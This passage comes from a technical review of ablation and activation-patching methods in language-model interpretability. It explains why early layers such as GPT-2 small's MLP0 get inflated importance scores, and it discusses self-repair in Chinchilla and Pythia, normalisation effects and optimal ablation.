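MLP9 seems to have a high score for a different reason. Lan and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to the residual stream after each layer, to see what the model would predict at that point. On 1,531 of 1,536 numeral prompts, the top prediction changed at MLP9 from the last number given to the next one. MLP9 thus appears to turn one item into the next, while MLP0 probably just lets the later layers tell items apart. On months, the two layers' ablation scores differ by less than one percentage point.

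If the extended-embedding account is right, MLP0 should also keep its role when a model gets better or worse at one task. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, trained GPT-2 small further on the name task. The average logit difference rose to 6.32 after one pass through the data and to 26.83 after 100. They also damaged the performance of other copies by training them on corrupted sentences that ended in a random name or the repeated name. They then retrained these copies on correct sentences until the ability returned.

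The changes were mostly in the attention heads. After all three kinds of training, MLP0 was still the only MLP that contributed much to the task. This is consistent with MLP0 representing the words and the heads handling processing specific to names. It is also consistent with MLP0 doing something specific to names that the extra training didn't change.

### Removing random neurons from the same layer

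A high score might also mean that MLP0 is fragile, so that almost any damage to it would disrupt the later layers. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, used a control that can test this. They removed a chosen group of neurons from a layer and measured the damage, then did the same with five random groups of the same size, drawn from the other neurons in that layer.

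The same layers follow the chosen and random neurons, so position can't explain a difference between the two groups. If removing random neurons does as much harm as removing the chosen ones, the layer is fragile and we learn little about the chosen neurons. If it does little harm, the damage from removing the chosen neurons reflects something particular to them.

Lepori and colleagues looked for neurons that encode whether a noun is singular or plural. They trained a mask that switches individual neurons on or off while the model's weights stay fixed. Training favoured masks that kept few neurons and made the layer's outputs fall into two clusters, one for singular nouns and one for plural. They then removed the selected neurons and checked whether the model preferred "is" to "are" after phrases such as "the farmer near the parents". The verb has to agree with the first noun, but they had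 trained the mask on the second, so the test shows whether the neurons handle nouns in general.

In GPT-2 small, removing the selected neurons from MLP0 lowered accuracy nearly to chance, the largest drop for any part of the model. Removing the same number of random neurons from MLP0 did no substantial harm, so the damage was specific to the selected neurons.

The result for GPT-2 medium was less clear. Removing the selected neurons caused large drops in both MLP0 and MLP1, but the control, removing random neurons, did more harm in MLP0 than in MLP1, so some of the drop in MLP0 may reflect the layer's general fragility.

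Random neurons from elsewhere in the network wouldn't serve this purpose, because they could differ from the chosen ones in position as well as function. A comparison by Lan and colleagues in Llama-2-7B, a larger model with 32 layers, has the same problem. Removing the heads they had identified for numerals made the model fail on 96% of simple counting prompts, while removing random sets of heads made it fail on 3%. The comparison doesn't show how much of this gap depends on the layers the chosen heads are in.

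*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) still uses random neurons as a control. It reports that removing neurons associated with the agent of a sentence, the one who performs the action, lowered performance by 9.4% in GPT-2 small, while removing random neurons changed it by 0.1%. In GPT-2 medium, removing the agent neurons lowered performance by only 0.8%.

Lepori and colleagues' same-layer control matches the number of neurons removed, but the selected neurons may have larger outputs than the random ones, so removing them may disturb the stream more. Kousar and Zia's shuffled disturbances match the size of the change instead of the number of neurons. A same-layer control also can't be used when the whole of MLP0 is knocked out, because there are no other neurons in the layer to sample.

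### Whether the high score is a mistake

One could object that the ablation score is correct. It measures the effect of removing MLP0, and without MLP0 the model stops predicting the right name. If later layers rely on MLP0 to tell names apart, then MLP0 is necessary, and it seems wrong to treat most of its score as a distortion.

This is correct as far as removal goes. But Wang and colleagues chose the name task to learn how the model picks a name, and a component that every task needs will score highly on any of them. Deleting the embedding before layer 0 would also ruin performance, yet nobody would conclude that the embedding identifies the repeated name. MLP0's score shows that the name task depends on the identity of the words, which was already clear. It provides very little evidence about whether MLP0 does anything for this task that it doesn't also do for months and numerals.

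A test of sufficiency may not help much here. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a component can be necessary for a behaviour without being sufficient to restore it. In their invented example, a neuron responds to the words "Nobel" and "Peace". Corrupting components one at a time shows that the embeddings, an attention head and the neuron are all necessary. Restoring them one at a time in a corrupted run shows that only the neuron is sufficient. But MLP0 could well pass both tests. If its output identifies every token, restoring it at every position would give the later layers most of the original prompt, from which they could compute the answer.

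Measuring direct effects doesn't settle the question either, because a component can be central to a task and still act mostly through later layers. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) compares direct and total effects for the MLPs of GPT-J, a 28-layer language model, on addition problems. MLPs 14 to 18 act mainly through later components, but they appear to build the model's representation of the sum. MLPs 19 to 27 then turn it into the answer token.

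*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends combining several interventions, including replacing part of the model with something simpler and checking whether the behaviour remains. For MLP0, the obvious replacement is a fixed table with one effective embedding per token. If GPT-2 small still chose the right name with this table, the task would need MLP0 only to represent single tokens.

The table might fall short because at least one of the heads that detect repeated names is in layer 0, and MLP0 reads the stream after that head has written to it. MLP0 could therefore be processing the signal that a name is a repeat, which a table of single words can't do. Any drop in the logit difference with the table in place would show how much the task depends on what MLP0 does with context.

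## Total and direct effects in Chinchilla 7B and Pythia

If removing an early layer harms the output mainly through later layers, its total effect should be much larger than its direct effect. McGrath and colleagues measured both effects for every layer of a 7-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. The early layers fit this prediction, but in most layers the direct effect was larger because later layers partly compensated for the removal. Ablation may therefore understate the importance of later layers as well as overstate that of early ones.

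The model has 32 layers, each with an attention layer and an MLP. McGrath and colleagues used 1,209 prompts from Counterfact, a collection of factual statements. Each prompt stopped just before the answer, as in "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each one, they tracked the logit of the model's top prediction minus the average logit over the vocabulary.

The experiments used resample ablation, replacing a layer's output with its output from each of 15 other prompts in separate runs. They averaged the 15 effects because results from single replacements varied widely. They replaced outputs only at the last word of the prompt, so an early layer's processing of the name "Honus Wagner" stayed intact. Ablating a layer at every position, as Wang and colleagues did with MLP0, removes more of the layer's contribution.

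For most prompts and layers, McGrath and colleagues found that the total effect, measured by ablation, was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large in every layer, since an ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers. The two measures were poorly correlated except in the late layers. Early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect, while in very late layers only the direct effect was notable, because few layers follow them.

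### How much later layers restore

To find out where the missing damage went, McGrath and colleagues ablated one layer and measured the direct effect of every later layer again. They added up the changes:

compensatory effect = sum over later layers of (direct effect in the ablated run − direct effect in the normal run)

If the scale factor in the final normalisation stays fixed, the change in the logit is the ablated layer's lost direct effect plus this sum. The sum includes damage as well as repair, so a positive total can include some damage. In the three-block network from the first section, ablating block 1 has a compensatory effect of −1, because blocks 2 and 3 each write 0.5 less. In the version where block 3's multiplier is −1/2, block 2's change is −0.5 and block 3's is +0.75, so the compensatory effect is +0.25.

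Ablating an attention layer in Chinchilla 7B often caused one later attention layer to raise the top token's logit more than before, as layer 20 did when layer 18 was missing. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect. Most other attention layers barely changed. Several late MLPs that normally lower the top token's logit also lowered it less. Attention accounted for more of the response when the ablated layer was early, and by the time layer 23 was the one ablated, almost all of the response came from the MLPs.

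For each attention layer, McGrath and colleagues then fitted a straight line across prompts to predict the compensatory effect from the layer's direct effect. The fit was best at layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variance. This figure measures how closely the prompts followed the line, so it would be 100% even if later layers restored exactly a tenth of the loss on every prompt. The share restored depends on the line's slope, which was below one at every layer after layer 13. In the middle layers, where the response was strongest, later layers restored roughly 70% of the lost logit, so a layer with a direct effect of 1 logit would get an ablation score of only about 0.3.

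Wang and colleagues had already seen backup heads take over in GPT-2 small and suspected that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. But DeepMind trained Chinchilla 7B without dropout, so the effect there must have another cause. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training itself occasionally breaks components, which would favor networks that can work without them.

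### Single heads on ordinary text

Removing a whole layer is a drastic change, and factual prompts are a narrow sample of text. Rushing and Nanda repeated the comparison with individual attention heads on ordinary training text. In Pythia-1B, one of a suite of open language models, they used a million tokens. They resample-ablated one head at a time with its output on unrelated text and recorded the logit of the correct next token. They defined

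self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

In Rushing and Nanda's example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, so the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. If an early head has a direct effect of 0.1 and ablating it lowers the logit by 0.6, the same calculation gives −0.6 − (−0.1) = −0.5. They call a negative result downstream breakage when the head's direct effect is positive.

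Rushing and Nanda plotted average self-repair against depth for three Pythia models, three GPT-2 models and Llama-7B. Many heads in the later layers had positive values. They labelled a region at the early-layer end of the chart "Early-Layer Breakage" but wrote that they do not focus on studying it, although breakage is the quantity that matters most for early layers.

Even exact figures for breakage would not separate the effect of lost information from that of unfamiliar inputs. The averages also include only the 2% of tokens on which each head had its highest direct effect. This suits a late head that writes the answer, but an early head may be most useful to later layers on quite different tokens.

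Repair was also uneven. For a single head, it could be far smaller than the direct effect on one token and larger than the direct effect on another. When it was larger, removing the head improved the prediction. For some heads in Pythia-410M, the direct effect and the change in logit had no clear relationship. Rushing and Nanda also report anecdotally that later layers don't seem to repair previous-token heads, which look back one word, or induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. They suggest that these functions may be too basic for the network to have alternatives.

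### Repair by the final normalisation

Some repair occurred even for heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B. Attention and the MLP run in parallel in each layer of this model, so no head or MLP comes after these heads. The only later step that can produce the repair is the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a scale factor proportional to the stream's length.

Write r for the final stream, S for its scale factor and u for the correct token's direction in the unembedding matrix. The logit is (r · u)/S. An ablation changes the head's output by d, so the stream becomes r + d and the scale factor becomes S′. The new logit is (r · u + d · u)/S′. Since r · u equals S times the old logit, and d · u equals S times the change in the head's direct effect,

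new logit = (S/S′) × (old logit + change in direct effect)

Subtracting the old logit and the change in direct effect leaves the repair:

self-repair = (S/S′ − 1) × (old logit + change in direct effect)

If the ablation leaves the length of the stream unchanged, the normalisation makes up none of the head's direct effect. If it shortens the stream, S/S′ is greater than 1, and the normalisation enlarges everything that remains. For example, if the logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, the new logit is 1.02 × 9.5 = 9.69, so it falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. The normalisation has made up 0.19, or 38% of the head's direct effect, although the stream shrank by only about 2%.

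A little geometry shows why ablation usually shortens the stream. If h is the head's output and q is everything else, the squared length of the stream is

|q + h|² = |q|² + 2 q · h + |h|²

Zero ablation removes the last two terms. This shortens the stream unless the other components point against the head strongly enough to make the sum of those terms negative. A head that predicts the right token usually points partly in the same direction as the other components, so the middle term tends to be positive too. Resample ablation substitutes a vector of similar length, which mostly restores the last term but not the middle one, so it should shorten the stream less reliably. For one last-layer head in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda found that the scale factor fell on 100% of the selected tokens under zero ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 90.66% under resample ablation.

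Estimates of how much this matters vary widely. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation repairs about 30% of a head's direct effect, on average across many layers. They treat the figure as rough because they kept only the top 2% of tokens and limited each token's percentage to between 0 and 100.

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) ablated ten GPT-2 XL heads that retrieve the right name in the indirect-object task. Normalisation supplied about 0.14 of the 0.97 logits of repair. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) had four models judge whether statements were true or false, and attributed at most 4.5% of the response to normalisation.

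Part of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of measure. A ratio of 1.02 adds 0.2 to a single logit of 10, but 0.08 to a difference of 4 between the logits of two names. Ahmad and colleagues also reversed the signal of one or two neurons instead of removing a head, and a reversal does not necessarily reduce the norm of the residual stream.

### Backup or release

The other sources of repair are later components. As in the toy model by McGrath and colleagues, a later component may either act as a backup when an earlier one is ablated, or normally counteract the earlier one's output and stop when that output is removed.

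Rushing and Nanda illustrate the second case with a component that adds x to a logit and a later one that subtracts 0.7x. Removing the first also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. They call this anti-erasure, and they traced much of it to small sets of neurons. In Llama-7B, a single neuron in the last MLP often compensated for at least 10% of the loss from an ablated head. The neurons that did this varied between prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

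Ahmad and colleagues argue that nearly all self-repair is of this kind. In each of their four models, they found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the true-or-false signal. They weakened this signal in steps until it was neutral and then reversed it. The contributions of later components changed roughly linearly, whereas a backup that switches on should show no response at first and then a jump.

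Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero; 52 of these opposed the main neurons and 16 reinforced them. Ahmad and colleagues chose components that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so the ratio may not hold for the rest of the network. On the name task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed a straight line, and all seven had an opposing effect.

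The distinction affects which measure is wrong. If a later component normally cancels 0.7 of a head's contribution of 1, the head adds only 0.3 to the answer, so its ablation score of 0.3 is right and its direct effect of 1 is too high. If a dormant backup supplies 0.7 only when the head is missing, the head contributes 1 in the normal run, so its ablation score of 0.3 is too low. McGrath and colleagues' 70% figure appears to combine both kinds of response, so we can't treat all of it as importance that ablation failed to detect.

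### What happens to a ranking

Suppose we rank two heads by ablation. The early head has a direct effect of 0.1, and ablating it causes another 0.5 of damage downstream, so it scores 0.6. The late head has a direct effect of 0.5, but repair offsets 0.3 of that, so it scores 0.2 instead of 0.5. The early head therefore looks three times as important as the late one, although its direct effect is a fifth as large.

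Repair lowers some later layers' scores more than others. When the last layer is ablated, only the normalisation can respond. In Chinchilla 7B, the strongest responses followed ablations in the middle layers, so repair should remove a larger share of the score there than in the final layers.

Model size also matters. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order. In each, they ablated enough name-retrieving heads to remove about 0.8 logits of direct contribution to the difference between the right and wrong names. They then repeated the ablation while holding two groups of later heads at their normal outputs: those that had compensated most, and those that normally suppress the predicted name. The table gives the losses in logits. A negative loss means the ablation helped the right name.

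| Model | Direct contribution removed | Loss at the output | Loss with selected heads held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

The rest of the network restored the whole loss in the three smaller models and about a third of it in the largest. Ablation scores would make the retrieval heads look useless in the 410M model and important in the 12B model, even though their direct contributions were almost the same. One reason is that suppression heads normally reduce the correct name's lead by 1.1 logits in the 410M model, compared with 0.2 in the 12B model, so ablation can release more suppression in the smaller model. A comparison of early and late layers in a small model may therefore not carry over to a large one.

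The last column also shows that repair and breakage occur together. In the 2.8B model, holding the selected heads fixed raised the loss to 1.77, twice what the ablated heads had contributed. The remaining components must have made the loss worse, and the repair masked this damage in the ordinary ablation. Some of this could be an artefact, since the experiment puts normal head outputs into a damaged network, a combination the model wouldn't otherwise produce.

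### Neighbouring layers that oppose each other

Later layers also counteract earlier ones without any ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2025) used about 100,000 tokens of text to compare the vectors that different layers add to the stream. It measured their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. In five of seven families of open models (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), the vectors from adjacent layers had an average similarity of about −0.2, while those from layers further apart were mostly unrelated or slightly aligned. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show this pattern.

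The opposition was strongest in the first two thirds of each network. Patrawala and colleagues scaled a layer's output up and down to test whether the next layer responds to it. Doubling the output strengthened the opposition, and reducing it weakened the opposition roughly in proportion. When they removed the output completely, the next layer tended to write in the missing layer's direction instead of against it, most strongly in the earlier layers.

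To see what this implies for deleting one layer of a pair, suppose layers 10 and 11 each write a vector of length 1, with a similarity of −0.2. Layer 11 then cancels 0.2 of what layer 10 wrote, leaving 0.8 in layer 10's direction. Suppose also that layer 11 writes 0.1 in that direction when layer 10 is deleted.

| Intervention | Left in layer 10's direction | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0 |
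| Delete 10, hold 11 at its normal output | −0.2 | −1 |
| Delete 10, let 11 respond | 0.1 | −0.7 |
| Delete 11 | 1 | +0.2 |
| Delete both | 0 | −0.8 |

Deleting layer 10 has a smaller effect than its output suggests, partly because layer 11 no longer cancels some of that output and partly because layer 11 compensates for the deletion. Deleting layer 11 removes the new information it wrote and also leaves the later layers with 0.2 of material that it would normally have cancelled. Its ablation score therefore depends partly on how much of layer 10's output it normally cancels.

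Deleting both layers 10 and 11 could do more or less harm than their separate scores suggest. It removes the problem of uncancelled material, but it also prevents layer 11 from filling in for layer 10. In the smallest MambaVision model, Kousar and Zia found several pairs of neighbouring layers whose joint removal did more harm than the sum of their separate removals.

An average of −0.2 also hides large differences between directions. Patrawala and colleagues calculated how a layer responds to a small change in each direction of the stream. In the fifty directions where the preceding layer's output was strongest, which together accounted for at least 15% of its variance, the responses clustered around −1 and +0.5. These play the same role as the multipliers in the three-block network, so the next layer cancels a change completely at −1 and enlarges it by half at +0.5. Deleting an early layer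 could therefore have almost no lasting effect in some directions and an inflated effect in others. However, the calculation holds only for small changes, and deleting a layer makes a large change.

In many current models, when an early layer is ablated, the layer directly after it repairs some of the damage. This complicates the idea that breakage happens early and repair happens late. When an early layer still has a high ablation score, the damage that reaches the output must outweigh the next layer's repair.

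### The direct effect as a correction

Layers could instead be ranked by their direct effects, which by definition exclude damage to later components. Direct effects also take little compute, since they can be calculated from a single normal run. For a late head that writes the answer into the residual stream, the direct effect may be close to what a researcher wants to know.

But ranking layers by direct effect would give the early ones almost no credit. In Chinchilla 7B, their direct effects were near zero even though removing them did great damage. A component's output at any position other than the last has no direct effect on the next word, as with MLP0's output at the names in GPT-2 small. If an early MLP identifies Honus Wagner at the tokens of his name, its direct effect on the answer "baseball" is zero, and later components at the final position get the credit. Ablation may give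 the early layer too much credit, but a direct-effect ranking would put it at the bottom even though the answer depends on its output.

Erasure causes a different error. Suppose an early head writes a vector that later heads use and then remove, and the vector happens to raise the right token's logit by 1. The head that wrote it gets a direct effect of +1, and the one that removed it gets −1. The first looks helpful and the second harmful, even though their direct effects on the final logit cancel. An early component's output is more exposed to this error than a late one's, because more layers can remove it.

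Ahmad and colleagues note that the calculation also becomes less reliable further from the output. The unembedding matrix is fitted to the final residual stream, and early layers may represent the same information differently. They think this is why earlier studies of self-repair found compensating components only in late layers. If they are right, some of the apparent difference between early breakage and late repair comes from the method of measurement.

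The definition of a direct effect leaves open how to treat the final normalisation. The usual shortcut keeps the final scale factor at its normal value. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compared this shortcut with subtracting a head's output from the final stream and recomputing the normalisation. Across the heads of GPT-2 small, the two results differed on average by 49% of the typical direct effect.

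They also produced versions of GPT-2 without this problem. They replaced the varying scale factors with fixed numbers, one normalisation step at a time, and trained the model briefly after each replacement. The error fell to zero, with only a small loss in prediction quality. But the modified model differs slightly from the original, and an exact direct effect still leaves out what later layers do with an early layer's output.

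Researchers can account for repair by ablating more components. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) removes a first set of components and then ranks the others by how much their own ablation effects have grown. Ablating a dormant backup has little effect in the intact network, but the effect grows once the components it backs up are gone. On the name task, this method recovered the backup heads that earlier work had identified. It can correct scores that are too low because a backup took over, but it wasn't designed to correct an early layer's score that is too high because ablating that layer made everything after it work worse.

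## Choosing a less disruptive replacement value

An ablation score also depends on what replaces the missing output. Ranking layers by their direct effects avoids damage to later layers by holding them fixed, but it gives early layers almost no score. Li and Janson let the later layers respond and try to disrupt them as little as possible. Their method, optimal ablation, replaces a component's output with the constant that keeps the model's predictions closest to normal. On GPT-2 small, this removes most of the damage that other replacements cause. Later layers still lose the information the component provided, which is a large part of why early layers score so highly.

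### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson ask how well the model could have performed without the component. To answer this, they change only the component's output, replacing it with a value that must carry no information about the current input. Zero, mean and resample ablation all meet this condition, yet they often give very different scores. If two replacements are equally uninformative and one does more harm, the extra harm can't come from the missing information.

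They therefore divide the damage into two kinds. Deletion is the loss of the information the original output carried. Spoofing is the harm done by the information the replacement carries instead. The replacement may conflict with the rest of the residual stream and produce activations that never occurred in training, as described in the first section. It may also indicate the wrong input, which can happen even when every activation looks normal.

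Li and Janson give an example with two possible inputs that have different correct answers, and a component whose output is the model's only information about which input it received. Without that information, a reasonable prediction would give each answer a probability of 50%, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. But if a researcher replaces the component's output with its output for the other input, the model gives the wrong answer a probability of 100% and the loss is infinite.

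*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) notes that zero ablation removes a component's average output, while mean ablation keeps it. The average carries no information about the current input, so any harm from removing it is spoofing, in which the replacement value itself disrupts later layers.

### Why no uninformative replacement does less damage

Li and Janson measure damage with the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. They compare the ablated model's prediction with the normal model's prediction on the same input. If the component's output is always the constant a, the average loss is

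g(a) = average over inputs x of KL(normal prediction on x, prediction on x with output a)

Optimal ablation uses the constant a* that minimizes g(a). No formula gives a* for a real network, so the method starts from the component's mean output and adjusts it by gradient descent, with the model's weights fixed.

The proof that this gives the smallest possible loss takes three steps:

1. Take any other method that draws its replacement A at random, independently of the input. Zero and mean ablation are special cases in which A never varies. In resample ablation, A is the component's output on a random prompt.
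2. Look only at the runs in which A took some particular value a. Since A is independent of the input, the inputs in those runs are an ordinary sample, and their expected loss is g(a).
3. The method's overall loss is therefore an average of values of g. None of these is below g(a*), so their average isn't either.

The difference between another method's loss and g(a*), the loss with the optimal constant, is entirely due to spoofing, because the optimal constant achieves a lower loss without revealing anything more about the input. The loss under optimal ablation may also include some spoofing, since even the best constant can mislead later layers a little.

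We can see the division in the three-block network from the first section. In one version, block 3 writes a third of its input when that input is between 2 and 4, and −1 otherwise. Suppose the stream starts at 1 and block 1 writes 0.5 on half the inputs and 1.5 on the other half. The normal outputs are 3 and 5. To keep the arithmetic simple, we'll measure squared error instead of KL divergence.

| Replacement for block 1's output | Output when 3 is normal | Output when 5 is normal | Average squared error |
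|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.25 |
| Its output on a random input | 3 or 5 | 3 or 5 | 2 |
| Its mean, 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

Any constant replacement makes the output the same on both inputs. The best single output for 3 and 5 is 4, which gives the smallest possible error, 1. The other 12.25 of zero ablation's 13.25 error is therefore spoofing. Mean ablation is optimal here because the blocks respond linearly within their normal range. Li and Janson note that the mean can be an arbitrarily poor choice in a highly nonlinear network.

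### The scores in GPT-2 small

Li and Janson tested the 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs of GPT-2 small on the task of choosing between two names. They also included counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on a closely matched prompt. The matched prompt keeps the original sentence but replaces the names with random distinct ones. Because most tokens stay the same, the inserted value rarely conflicts with the rest of the residual stream.

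The replacement value in counterfactual ablation still depends on the original sentence, so the proof, which covers only fully uninformative replacements, doesn't apply. Counterfactual ablation could therefore in principle do less damage than the optimal constant. However, it requires prompts that line up word for word. In Li and Janson's example, adding "not" to "Paris is a city in the country of" shifts every word after it, so most positions would receive the representation of a different word.

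In the table, the gap is the average KL divergence from the normal predictions. The third column gives the optimal gap as a share of each method's gap for the median component. The last column gives the correlation between each method's ranking of the components and the counterfactual ranking.

| Replacement | Mean gap | Optimal gap as share of this gap (median) | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
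|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Mean over counterfactual prompts | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, spoofing accounts for at least 89% of the zero-ablation score and at least 67% of the mean-ablation score. Resample ablation inserts realistic values, but on average it does nearly as much damage as zero ablation. One reason is that the prompts follow several templates, so a random prompt usually has different words at almost every position. Li and Janson found that resampling did relatively little harm on a task with a single template.

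The median component kept 33.0% of its mean-ablation gap, but the average optimal gap is only 8.6% of the average mean-ablation gap. Since half of the components kept at least 33.0%, the average could fall this far only if the components with the largest mean-ablation scores lost a bigger share than the rest. Spoofing therefore inflated the highest scores the most.

Optimal ablation's correlation of 0.907 with counterfactual ablation is the highest in the table. Li and Janson chose counterfactual ablation as the best of the earlier methods because it was designed to avoid conflicting information, but it isn't a ground truth. Agreement with it is reasonable support for optimal ablation but can't show which method is right where the two disagree.

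Li and Janson tested whether the tuned constants simply let the model do the task another way. They used circuits, which are small sets of connections that should be enough for a task when everything else is ablated. With everything outside the circuit replaced by optimal constants, random circuits had a loss of 2.723 on the name task, compared with 0.176 for circuits found by a search. So the constants couldn't make unrelated parts of the model do the task.

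"Optimal Ablation for Interpretability" acknowledges that optimal ablation may bring out mechanisms the model doesn't normally use. It considers a complex task unlikely to have many dormant alternatives, but the backup heads in GPT-2 small are a possible counterexample. Gradient descent favours any constant that reduces the loss, including one that triggers self-repair. A component with a good backup could therefore get a very low score under optimal ablation even though the model relies on it in a normal run.

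### What remains of an early layer's score

If we replace block 1 of the three-block network with its best constant, the block's output is wrong by 0.5 on each input, but the final output is wrong by 1 because blocks 2 and 3 read the altered stream and write the wrong amounts too. Block 3 has the same best constant, 1, and replacing it makes both its own output and the final output wrong by 0.25 on each input.

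| Block | Error in the block's own output | Error in the final output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 4/3 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |

These ratios equal the inflation factors from the first section. Optimal ablation has removed the error caused by block 3's strange response to unfamiliar inputs, but block 1's score still includes the effects of its ablation on two later blocks. Early blocks therefore still get inflated scores for the information lost when they are ablated.

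MLP0 in GPT-2 small should behave similarly. If later heads use its output to tell names apart, they will fail whatever constant replaces it. Some spoofing may also remain. Li and Janson note that if a component normally conveys strong and exact information about the input, there may be no value that hedges between the possibilities. A layer that identifies each token fits that description well. MLP0's score could therefore fall a great deal and still be the highest in the model.

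Li and Janson don't test whether early components fall in the ranking. For single components, they report averages, median ratios and correlations over all 156 components, without breaking them down by layer. The largest scores shrank most, but we don't know whether those scores belonged to early layers.

### Restoring layers in factual recall

Li and Janson report results by layer for causal tracing, which works in the opposite direction to ablation. The researcher corrupts the subject of a factual prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", so that the model can no longer give the right answer. The researcher then restores the normal output of one layer, or of several neighbouring layers, and measures how much of the right answer's probability returns. Researchers usually corrupt the subject by adding random noise to its embeddings, but Li and Janson replaced the embeddings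 with an optimised constant.

In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the constant showed clearer differences between attention layers than noise did. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last word recovered 42.6% of the lost probability with the constant, whereas no window of five attention layers recovered more than 20.2% with noise. Windows centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered an average of only 1.7% with the constant, compared with 7.0% with noise, so noise had made some middle layers look mildly useful when they probably weren't.

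However, corrupting the subject with the constant instead of noise made some of the earliest attention layers look more important. Li and Janson restored windows of nine attention layers at the subject's tokens. With noise, the results were slightly positive across layers 0 to 30, while with the constant, layers 0 to 5 and 25 to 30 stood out strongly. This doesn't contradict the idea that ablation inflates the importance of early layers, because restoring a layer tests whether its output is sufficient for the answer, not whether it is necessary.

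In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared corrupting the prompt with noise and swapping its subject for a similar one, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". They restored groups of five neighbouring MLPs in GPT-2 XL at the subject's last token. The effect had a clear peak around layer 16 under noise, but this peak hardly stood out with swapped subjects. Across group sizes, the peak was two to five times higher under noise.

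The first three layers also had large effects, but Zhang and Nanda set these aside in a footnote because MLP0 strongly influences GPT-2's output whatever the task. That is sensible for a study of where the model recalls facts, but it means that one of the more careful comparisons of these methods provides little evidence about the layers most likely to have inflated scores.

A poor choice of corruption can give an early component a score with the wrong sign. On the name task, noise and swapping picked out different sets of attention heads. Head 10 in layer 0 normally helps by detecting that a name has occurred twice, but under noise it appeared to harm performance. Zhang and Nanda found that the head had largely lost its usual attention to the first occurrence. They suspect that noise disrupts early layers most because those layers read the noisy embeddings directly.

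They don't conclude that noise always exaggerates, since on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, swapping tokens produced a stronger concentration in particular MLPs than noise did. They recommend swapping mainly because the corrupted prompt is still an ordinary prompt that the model can process normally.

### When the replacement changes the ranking

In *Beyond Importance*, Guo, Du and Chen (2026) directly compared two replacement values for MLP0, also using GPT-2 small and factual prompts. They replaced each attention layer's or MLP's output at the last word, either with zero or with its output on another prompt. To keep the second replacement realistic, they chose the other prompt from the ten most similar, judged by the model's confidence and each layer's direct contribution to the answer. They then compared the average squared change that each replacement caused in the correct answer's lead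 over a wrong one.

Swapping in MLP0's output from another prompt had 2.31 times the effect of zeroing it. The model normally completes "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" with "Yahoo", but when Guo and colleagues replaced MLP0's output with its output from "Cologne Carnival can be found in", "Yahoo" fell from first to 95th. MLP0 ranked first of the 24 layers and MLPs under swapping and ninth in their main zero-ablation ranking. The change in rank is less certain than the ratio, because an appendix to the paper also ranks MLP0 first under zero and mean ablation.

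Guo and colleagues interpret the larger swap effect as evidence that MLP0 carries content that later layers use. In Li and Janson's terms, much of that effect is spoofing. These interpretations are compatible. Wrong content can only do harm if later layers respond to it, so the swap shows that they read MLP0's output. But the size of the harm measures how much the wrong content disrupts their computation, which can be much more than having no content would.

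When Guo and colleagues kept the swapped output but held the late layers' outputs at that position to their normal values, 82% of the squared change disappeared. Late MLPs alone accounted for 57 percentage points of this, and late attention alone for 17. So even with a realistic replacement from a similar prompt, MLP0's high score came mostly from how later layers responded to the swapped output.

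The result was reversed on the name task, where zeroing MLP0 at the last word did more harm than swapping its output. MLP0's input at that position is mainly the final word of the prompt. On factual prompts, the words near the end help to specify which fact the model should supply, so content from another prompt can change the question. Guo and colleagues found that the swap's effect fell from 0.214 to 0.081 when the other prompt asked for the same kind of fact, but only to 0.172 when it kept the same subject. Whether zero or a realistic output is less disruptive therefore depends on the task.

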